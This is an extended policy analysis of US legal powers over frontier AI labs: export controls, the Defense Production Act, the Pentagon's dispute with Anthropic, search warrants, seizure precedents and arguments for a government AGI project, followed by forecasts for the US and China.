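Officials have already used export controls against a frontier lab. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, which limit sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad. They don't make information secret, but they can have part of the same effect by limiting who may see it.

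Export controls also apply inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in San Francisco is exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company may need a license for this "deemed export". Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*. The rule would not have restricted access by Alfozan, the engineer in the OpenAI recorder case, because he was a permanent resident.

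Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, export controls don't cover research that its authors intend to publish, but they can cover a result once a company decides to keep it proprietary. A lab that stops publishing to protect itself after a theft therefore brings more of its work within the government's reach. Much proprietary technology can be exported to most countries without a license, but the government can change that by adding the technology to a control list.

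In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department would normally approve applications for 18 low-risk countries, counting the United States, and refuse the rest, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the listed countries, so American labs could go on employing foreign researchers much as before.

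In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal did not take effect until November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. The repeal removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Between those dates, Commerce showed that it could act without a rule. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the danger, and covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.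 *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and calls the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company so far.

On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. By July 1 it had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited set of users, as it had been before the controls.

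The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no earlier case in which Commerce treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS held in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give the bureau the power on which the letter relied. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual lawsuits against agencies, so plaintiffs have few other arguments.

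This episode only partly supports the fear about reporting. The government did issue a drastic order after senior officials learned of a security weakness at a lab. But they reportedly heard about it from another American company, which had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic's silence would not have prevented the order. No foreign state had broken in. Politics may also have played a part. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a column from July, suggests that the administration may have been strong-arming a company it disliked, after Anthropic tried to put ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. A lab on better terms with the White House might be treated less harshly.

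### How secrecy could follow a report

After an intrusion, a lab would most likely become subject to classification rules by accepting government help. Suppose a lab tells the FBI that a foreign intelligence service has copied some of its research. The NSA may know how this group works and where the files went, but that information is classified. A few of the lab's security staff must get clearances and sign lifelong nondisclosure agreements before they can hear it. To keep it on site, the lab needs an approved facility and a contract that sets out its duties.

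Once the government shares classified information about an intrusion with a lab's employees, anything they write that draws on it is classified too. If the NSA tells them in a classified briefing that the hackers came in through a certain router, a memo giving that as the reason to replace the company's routers is classified. The lab's existing research notes don't become classified, because the government still doesn't own or control them.

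Government help extends to the research itself only later, if at all. The government might offer secure computers for the lab's most sensitive training runs, or pay it to study how an adversary could use the stolen model. Work the lab does under such a contract is "produced for" the government, so it meets a condition for classification that the lab's private research did not. The lab can decline any of these offers, unless officials use the Defense Production Act to force a contract on it. In practice, refusing gets harder each time because the lab has come to rely on the help.

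People who sign away the right to speak also lose most of their constitutional protection. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without the review he had promised the agency. Although the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, the Supreme Court awarded the government his profits in 1980.

The labs' cooperation with the government has already brought some secrecy, without any intrusion. The White House has asked them to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. It discussed the framework for these reviews with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition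 wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht expects control to build up through hurried measures like these. Officials often half-reverse them, he writes, "but something usually sticks". Semafor's columnist is less worried. He doubts that there is much to hide yet, and thinks some secrecy is sensible if the reviews give the government early notice of new hacking abilities.

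### The effect on foreign researchers

The harm from these restrictions depends on who works at the lab. A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 are citizens, 200 are permanent residents and 200 hold work visas.

| Measure | Researchers it would shut out |
|---|---|
| The January 2025 control on weights, now repealed | Almost none, because regular staff were exempt |
| A license requirement for sharing the lab's technology with foreign persons | The 200 on visas, until Commerce approves each license |
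| Clearances for a 20-person security team with the same mix of staff | 8 of the 20 |
| Classification of the lab's core research | All 400 non-citizens, and the 600 citizens until they get clearances |

The last two rows follow from the rule that only citizens can normally hold a security clearance. Non-citizens can get limited access in rare cases, but not to top-secret material.

The number of researchers affected understates the disruption, because researchers work in teams. If this lab assigned people to teams of five at random, a license requirement would affect at least one member of about 67% of the teams. Classification would affect at least one member of about 92%, so almost every project would have to stop and reorganize.

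The excluded researchers would also take what they remember to their next employer, possibly abroad. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Officials stripped him of his clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties, then let him leave in 1955 for China, where he went on to lead the missile program. A lab trying to keep algorithmic secrets from Beijing should be wary of frustrating several hundred people who know them.

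Classification would gradually harm publishing. Even a harmless paper from a cleared team would need official review, and in a fast-moving field, its results may no longer be new after a six-month wait. Some researchers choose employers partly for the freedom to publish. But labs have already cut back on publishing for commercial reasons, so the most secretive ones have less to lose than universities do.

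### Legal limits, and the problem of work already stolen

If the government tried to stop a lab that had signed no agreement from publishing, it would face the rule that courts apply to almost any ban on speech before publication. Under the Pentagon Papers ruling, the government bears a heavy burden of justification. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that burden, but he relied on an explicit statute. No such statute covers a paper on cheaper training, and the paper's potential harm is much harder to describe to a judge. The Fifth Amendment adds a financial limit. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a lab could demand compensation if the government put its best methods off limits.

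These limits protect publication better than access. A court would probably let a lab publish its paper, but it might take months to decide whether Commerce could stop the lab's Chinese or Indian employees from using an unreleased model, and by then those employees might have left.

Even a lawful classification order could come too late to help. Classifying a lab's research after a foreign state has copied it keeps it from nearly everyone except that state. Other companies can't study the stolen method to predict what the state will build, and the public can't judge the danger. Executive Order 13526 does allow classification after a theft, since a leak doesn't automatically declassify anything. But the *Progressive* case showed how hard it is to defend secrecy once the information is out.

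This argument is strongest for research ideas, which rivals often rediscover on their own, and weaker elsewhere. A spy service has good reason not to share the research it steals, so secrecy may still keep that research from other governments and criminal gangs. Classifying model weights would change less than it seems, because labs already keep their best weights secret and stealing them is already a crime. Classification would add vetted staff and approved storage, but a security mandate could require both without restricting publication.

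The better reason to classify research after a theft is to protect the work that the intruder hasn't seen. An intelligence service that got in once will try again, and next year's models may matter more than the ones it took. But classifying that work would make sense only if officials could keep it safer than the lab did, and the government has lost secrets of its own, including the design data that sat on the open shelves at Los Alamos.

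## Compelled access and nationalization

American officials have several legal ways to access a lab's work, but very few to take over the company without a vote in Congress.

### Demands for information

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Title VII of the Act lets officials require reports, inspect a company's records and take sworn testimony when they need the information to carry out the Act, even without an emergency. The Commerce Department usually makes these demands on the president's behalf. A company can ask officials to keep its answers confidential, or it can refuse and argue in court that the demand has nothing to do with the Act. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

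President Biden used this power on AI labs in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 covered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that the state laws later adopted. They had to report their training plans, the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model do harm), who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected physically and digitally. They did not have to report a theft of the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposed rule never took effect.

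Trump's revocation ended the demand but not the power behind it, so a later president could issue a similar order in a day if the Defense Production Act is still in force. Congress had extended the Act through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). On October 8 Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, the part of the Act that pays for production (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Five days later, Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) still described a law that presidents of both parties use to steer the economy. This suggests that the Act survived but doesn't prove it, because the government may keep paying out on commitments it made before an expiry date. If the Act lapsed, officials can't send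 new information demands under it until Congress restores it.

### Orders to serve the government first

Title I of the Act lets an official, usually at the Pentagon, attach a priority rating to an order. The company must fill that order before its other customers' orders. The military routinely rates its orders, including those for software. The official only has to find that the order promotes the national defense, and Grabow complains that the meaning of "national defense" keeps expanding. The Act protects the company from lawsuits by the customers it keeps waiting.

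Title I contains two broader powers that officials have seldom used. The president can make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and he can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Some agencies believe they can also order a company to produce something it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and that it didn't.

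That disagreement could matter after a theft. The Pentagon might want to study the stolen model to learn what the thief can do with it. A lab that already sells the model would struggle to fight a priority order for access, but one that has never released it can answer that it doesn't supply that product. Federal rules let companies reject priority orders on that ground unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

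### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The government has once threatened to use Title I against an AI lab. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

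Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026 and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened that he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Experts called that use of the law unprecedented, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren warned it would shatter bipartisan support for the Act.

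Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legality of such an order would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it only wanted Claude without the contract terms, it could argue that this was the same product on different conditions, which the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording slightly favors the government here, but that an order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and forcing a company to make one might also violate its freedom of speech. A lab that received either order would probably comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days.

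The Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to serve it, but Hegseth never used the Act, so no judge had to decide the question. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the results differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that the statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and that it did not apply to Anthropic. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts under a 2018 law with broader wording. That law covers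 the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Two of the three judges held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even with good motives. The dissenting judge warned that officials could now use the law against any contractor that enforces contract terms they dislike.

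An exclusion under the 2018 law is hard for a company to overturn. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the decision was reasonable and said it would resolve ambiguities in the government's favor, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). When the same court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the military's needs during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

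Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

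No intrusion or report started this dispute, so it isn't evidence that reporting leads to control. But it could worry a lab that has a break-in to report, because Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memo that called Anthropic "hostile", is now designing the system through which labs will report breaches. Two days after he wrote the memo, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, so the memo may have been partly a bargaining position. That possibility would do little to reassure a company that had to give him an account of its security failures.

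### Testing before release

The government already gets access to unreleased models without compelling anyone. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up an arrangement in which labs submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials test the models under classified procedures and promise confidentiality, and the order rejects any licensing system. The White House had pulled back a slightly different version of the order in late May.

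The order applies to models based on their capabilities, so a theft doesn't bring a model under it. The lab can decline, so it has no penalty to contest in court. But several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and constant consultation. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed the labs that the government has other ways to hold up a release. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, reportedly alerted officials to the weakness that led to the restriction. If a lab rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider may also know about a break-in, and the lab can't control whom the provider tells.

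### Entering a company's computers after a hack

The FBI has gone into private companies' servers to deal with an intrusion without asking the owners first. Early in 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email for many organizations. Microsoft blamed the first attacks on a Chinese state group. The hackers left behind web shells, small programs that let them come back whenever they liked. Many owners removed these programs, but hundreds of servers still had them in April, when a federal judge in Houston approved a warrant for the FBI to do the following:

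1. Connect to each web shell over the internet and enter the hackers' password.
2. Copy the web shell as evidence.
3. Send a command that made the server delete it.
4. Try to tell the owner afterwards, by email or through the owner's internet provider.

The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious software. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure had made the operation possible by letting one judge issue a warrant for hacked computers in many parts of the country. The Justice Department has since used the same approach against Chinese hackers on home and office routers and, in an operation announced in January 2025, on more than 4,000 American computers.

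If a lab reported an intrusion and then refused to cooperate, the FBI could use the report to apply for an ordinary search warrant. It would need to show that someone had probably committed a crime and that the lab's servers probably held evidence of it, and the report would help greatly with both. Being the victim would not protect the lab from a search, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that police may get a warrant to search the premises of people they don't suspect of anything. There is no public case of the FBI searching a frontier lab this way, and a lab that reported an intrusion would normally invite the agents in.

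The lab could usually challenge the search only after it happened. But the warrant would limit what the agents took, and it would not allow them to run the lab's models or stay in the building. The main risk is that agents who copy a whole server as evidence also copy any weights stored on it.

### Seizing a company

In April 1952, hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He feared that a strike would leave troops in Korea short of weapons. The companies' managers kept running the mills, but on the government's instructions. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was illegal, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power.

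Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered in 1947 whether to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and had decided against it. A president who seized an AI lab after a theft would also have no statute authorizing it, but he could argue that Congress had merely been silent about AI, which would make his case stronger than Truman's.

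At the time, two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, and Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met them. Congress let one, a section of the Defense Production Act, expire in 1953. The other, in the military draft law, is still in force. It lets the president seize and run a company's plant if the company refuses to fill a military order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. Congress wrote that clause with factories in mind, and no court has decided whether it covers access to an AI model. A theft would not trigger it unless the military then placed an order and the lab refused it.

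*Youngstown* protects a company's property more than its business with the government. Anthropic cited it against Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other arguments but rejected this one because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

The successful American takeovers rested on a statute or the company's consent. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the owners got them back in 1920. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward out of his office after the retailer defied a wartime labor board. In 2008 and 2009 the government took majority stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors because the companies needed money to survive. The leading labs do not need a rescue today, but they depend on investors,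 and a lab might need one if a disaster scared its investors away.

The closest precedent for a takeover after a security failure is airport screening. Private firms screened passengers until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two months later Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, and federal employees took over the work. The example is uncomfortable for AI labs because Congress acted quickly and the government has kept control of screening since. But the comparison is limited, because screening was a low-wage service that the government could staff within a year, and the public had seen it fail.

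Taking over a lab would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by September, according to the National Law Review. That is 60% of the record $1.5 trillion defense budget the Pentagon was seeking in June, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. Congress would have to find this money to buy one of several labs, and the government would then have to persuade the researchers to stay.

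### Government stakes

Buying part of a company is cheaper than nationalizing it, and the Trump administration has done it repeatedly. In August 2025 it turned about $9 billion in federal grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10%. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government has much more say over U.S. Steel, though it holds only a single "golden share". It demanded this share as a condition of approval when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm in June 2025. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters, cutting planned investment or shifting jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI lab might let the government veto the release of a model or the opening of a data center overseas.

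The government had that leverage because a separate, permanent section of the Defense Production Act lets it block foreign investments that threaten national security. Labs that raise money from foreign funds may need the same approval. If investigators traced a theft to a country whose state fund owned part of the lab, officials could review the investment and might ask for a golden share in return for letting it stand.

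In June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, according to The Cairo Review. But when Michael was asked on September 16 whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he replied "I hope not" and said he didn't want the government to "get in the middle" of running them, BOL News reports.

### What people mean by nationalization

People use the word for arrangements that would feel very different from inside a lab.

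| Form | Who owns the lab | Who decides on releases, staff and security | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The government, or private owners with no say | Federal officials | An act of Congress and payment to the owners |
| Forced merger into one project | The government, or several companies jointly | A single project leadership under federal direction | Control of several labs at once |
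| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders | The company, with officials holding a veto or a strong say over key decisions | Contracts, stakes and rules, mostly under existing law |

A forced merger would be the hardest to arrange, because officials would have to overcome the owners of several rival companies instead of one. The best precedent is Wilson's railroad takeover, in which federal managers ran competing lines as a single system and made them share freight cars and terminals. A voluntary version would be much easier, because the Defense Production Act lets the president approve agreements between competitors for national defense and protects the participants from antitrust suits. Trump used this provision in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together, according to CBS News. The labs might welcome the antitrust protection, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly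 coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States, through early access to models, military contracts and pressure over releases. Whether this counts as nationalization depends partly on the definition. The government has a strong say over who may use certain models but none over who runs the labs or what they research. The Fable 5 restriction was much closer to a government command than the September accord was.

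### Legal triggers and political reasons

Most of these powers don't depend on an intrusion, so a report seldom unlocks anything that officials couldn't already do.

| Power | What officials need before they can use it | Would a report of a state intrusion supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | A link to the Defense Production Act's purposes | Officials can make the link without a report |
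| Priority order | A finding that the order promotes national defense | It would support the finding, but they don't need it |
| Early testing under the June order | The lab's agreement | No |
| Search warrant | Probable cause that the lab's systems hold evidence of a crime | Yes, in most cases |
| Exclusion from military contracts | A reasonable fear that someone may tamper with the product | Quite possibly |
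| Seizure under the draft law | A refused military order | No |
| Golden share | A foreign investment that needs approval, or the owners' consent | Only if the investor has ties to the intruder |
| Nationalization by statute | Votes in Congress | No, though it would help to win them |

Discussions of this fear pay too little attention to the exclusion power. The California court threw out Anthropic's designation because a company enforcing its own terms isn't an adversary sabotaging a system. A foreign intelligence service inside a lab's training systems would be an adversary, and it might have planted hidden behavior in a model that the Pentagon uses. A lab that reported such an intrusion would therefore give officials better grounds to exclude it than they had against Anthropic. Officials would still have to follow the statute's procedures, which include considering whether a milder step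 would be enough. A lab that could show the intruder had only copied files would have a strong case for a milder step.

A lab that loses Pentagon business may, to win it back, accept conditions that officials couldn't impose directly, such as government security staff or vetting of its researchers. This is probably the most realistic legal route from a report to something like soft nationalization.

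Even if the law doesn't require a report, one can also help officials in court. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, but they look for a record. Judge Lin found the record against Anthropic slim and noted that the Pentagon's justifications kept changing. A confirmed theft by China would give officials a specific danger to cite.

### Forecasts for the United States

Few published forecasts give a probability of nationalization. The Cairo Review article predicts that Washington will move in stages. Officials would first ask for reports and tests, then require permission for some releases, and then tie the labs to the government through classified work and military contracts. They would seriously consider a takeover only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. The article concludes that the country is not close to formal nationalization and predicts that the labs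 will end up resembling defense contractors.

It lists four developments that could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major training run or leap in capability that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Theft from a lab isn't on the list, but it could contribute to two of the four. Stolen research might produce the Chinese breakthrough, and if officials discovered that a lab had concealed the theft, they would have learned about something important too late.

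Others expect faster change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that some form of government project to build human-level AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought private labs might work for the state as defense contractors do, without a formal takeover. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, comes close to the fear about reporting. In it, China steals a leading lab's best model in February 2027. The lab's leaders tell the White House, which adds military and intelligence personnel to the lab's security team and supervises the company more closely. In one of the two endings, the president later uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival labs' projects and transfer most of their computing power to the leading lab.

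The scenario assumes that the lab itself detects the theft almost immediately and can tell that a state was responsible, which real victims of espionage often can't. Even so, the government's response is closer to soft nationalization than to a seizure. The ending that uses the Defense Production Act goes well beyond anything officials have tried with the law since the Korean War, and the trailing labs would surely sue.

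Full nationalization would probably require an act of Congress, and at least some members have begun to consider the idea. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, according to The Cairo Review. The president would also have to drop his preference for voluntary arrangements. The theft of a model probably wouldn't bring about both changes by itself, but it might if the stolen model were then used to attack Americans.

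### Forecasts for China

*AI 2027* also predicted that China would nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and gather its best researchers in one secure zone. That had not visibly happened by December 2026. The Cairo Review's article describes a government that steers private labs through registration rules, data laws, purchasing and access to computing power, and has little need to own them. Beijing also wants the labs to keep competing and to retain their best engineers, and a takeover could drive some of them away.

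The article lists several conditions that might change Beijing's mind. A lab might become indispensable and then resist official guidance, or one of its models might cause a serious safety or political incident. War over Taiwan could also change Beijing's position, as could the use of foreign data centers or investors that it found unacceptable. Perhaps the most important condition, according to the article, is evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, the article predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licenses, mandatory access and party officials inside the company.

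The two governments also influence each other. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let private companies overrule it on AI, and many American analysts regard China's labs as effectively nationalized. If Washington took over a lab in response to a Chinese theft, Beijing would have a reason to take over one of its own.

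## The case for welcoming government control

Some people want the government control that labs fear. They think private companies can't protect a technology this dangerous, or shouldn't own it, and that officials should step in before everything worth protecting is stolen. On that view, a lab that reports a break-in and loses some of its independence has done the country a service.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

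The best-known version comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published about two months after OpenAI fired him. He had already raised the danger of Chinese espionage in his memo inside the company. Two chapters, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Project", contain the argument:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide military competition. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the whole existing American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
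2. China and other states will make stealing it their top intelligence priority, and no private company can hold off a state that tries that hard.
3. Only the government has the legal powers and the expertise to protect it.
4. So the government will take charge of building it, by 2027 or 2028.
5. It should, because every alternative is worse.

He says his main claim is that the project is coming, and that nobody can yet know whether it will be any good. If he is right, the fear about reporting is mostly mistaken. A report might make the project start sooner, but a lab that kept quiet would end up in it too.

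Part of Aschenbrenner's evidence that companies can't hold off a state is how little they had tried. According to the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Google DeepMind probably had the best security of any lab, yet it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 meant having some chance against a top-priority attack by the most capable states. Thousands of people at the labs could see the most important research secrets, though only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough. Aschenbrenner thought those secrets could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power.

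A lab could fix much of this by itself. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the business in an hour's conversation. Copying them would help a lab against ordinary industrial espionage. He argues that only the government will be enough at a later stage, when Chinese spies make the labs their first priority. His source is an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a crash program by the company, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance to single digits. The people who called for a national sprint to reach SL5 seem to share that pessimism, but it's weak support for a step the conclusion depends on.

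The government advantages he describes are mostly powers that a company lacks. Officials can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard a data center like a military base and draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. Researchers would work in sealed rooms built for classified material, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and staff would have less freedom to leave.

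Two of his other reasons would hold even if nobody stole anything. He thinks no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon, and he notes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also expects competing labs to cut corners on safety, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could stop for a few months to check its work.

### What he means by "the Project"

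Aschenbrenner says the project might look like literal nationalization but doesn't need to. He expects something closer to defense contracting, with the labs, the big cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture that deals with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests the Senate confirm the people in charge.

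This would leave a lot in private hands by the standards of weapons programs. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He also expects companies to sell civilian products once the most dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

Still, the history of defense contracting won't comfort a lab that wants to stay independent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recounts how William Perry, then the deputy secretary of defense, told industry executives after a dinner in the 1990s to plan for permanently lower military spending. Within a couple of decades, mergers had reduced more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the money the department commits to contracts each year. The government influenced the firms as their main customer, without expropriating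 those that disappeared.

### What would wake Washington

Aschenbrenner expects the mood to change as it did in March 2020, when a government that had ignored the coronavirus for weeks shut the country down and spent trillions. In his account, AI keeps making startling leaps, scientists and executives gradually agree that superintelligence is close, and then something frightening happens. Perhaps a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or hacks critical systems on its own. By 2026 or 2027, officials are asking whether the country needs another Manhattan Project.

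Espionage is one of the most likely shocks. He calls the discovery of Chinese infiltration "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger", because every member of Congress would have an opinion about it. A lab's report of a state intrusion would therefore be one of the events he is waiting for. He would rather the government stepped in early, because officials will need a couple of years to harden security, learn the subject and build a merged lab that works, and the secrets will already be gone if they wait until the last moment.

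He doesn't expect them to do it gracefully. The Manhattan Project, his main precedent, began with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and made him wait months for it. The same committee ignored a British report in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort started only that December. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to praying for the best. He complained that almost nobody was working out how to run such a project well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) has since set out seven safety features for one, giving first priority to repeated checks of how hard it is to make the AI do what its makers intend.

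Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the subject. His 2024 biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says he launched the fund alongside the essay. The fund gives him a reason to want people to believe that AGI is near. It gives him less reason to want the state to run the labs, since investors rarely do well in a government takeover, so the conflict of interest is a stronger reason to doubt his timeline than to doubt his case for government control.

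### Gladstone's evidence that China is already inside

Harris and Harris (2025), the brothers behind Gladstone AI, go further than Aschenbrenner in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, lab researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs.

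Their evidence is of very uneven quality:

- A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience told them that the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated.
- Lab insiders told them, in an earlier investigation, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.
- A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached university students in China.
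- A former OpenAI researcher said the company had left two flaws open for months that together would have let someone reach and remove its most valuable weights.
- Public cases include Linwei Ding's theft from Google and a Chinese group's phishing emails to OpenAI staff.

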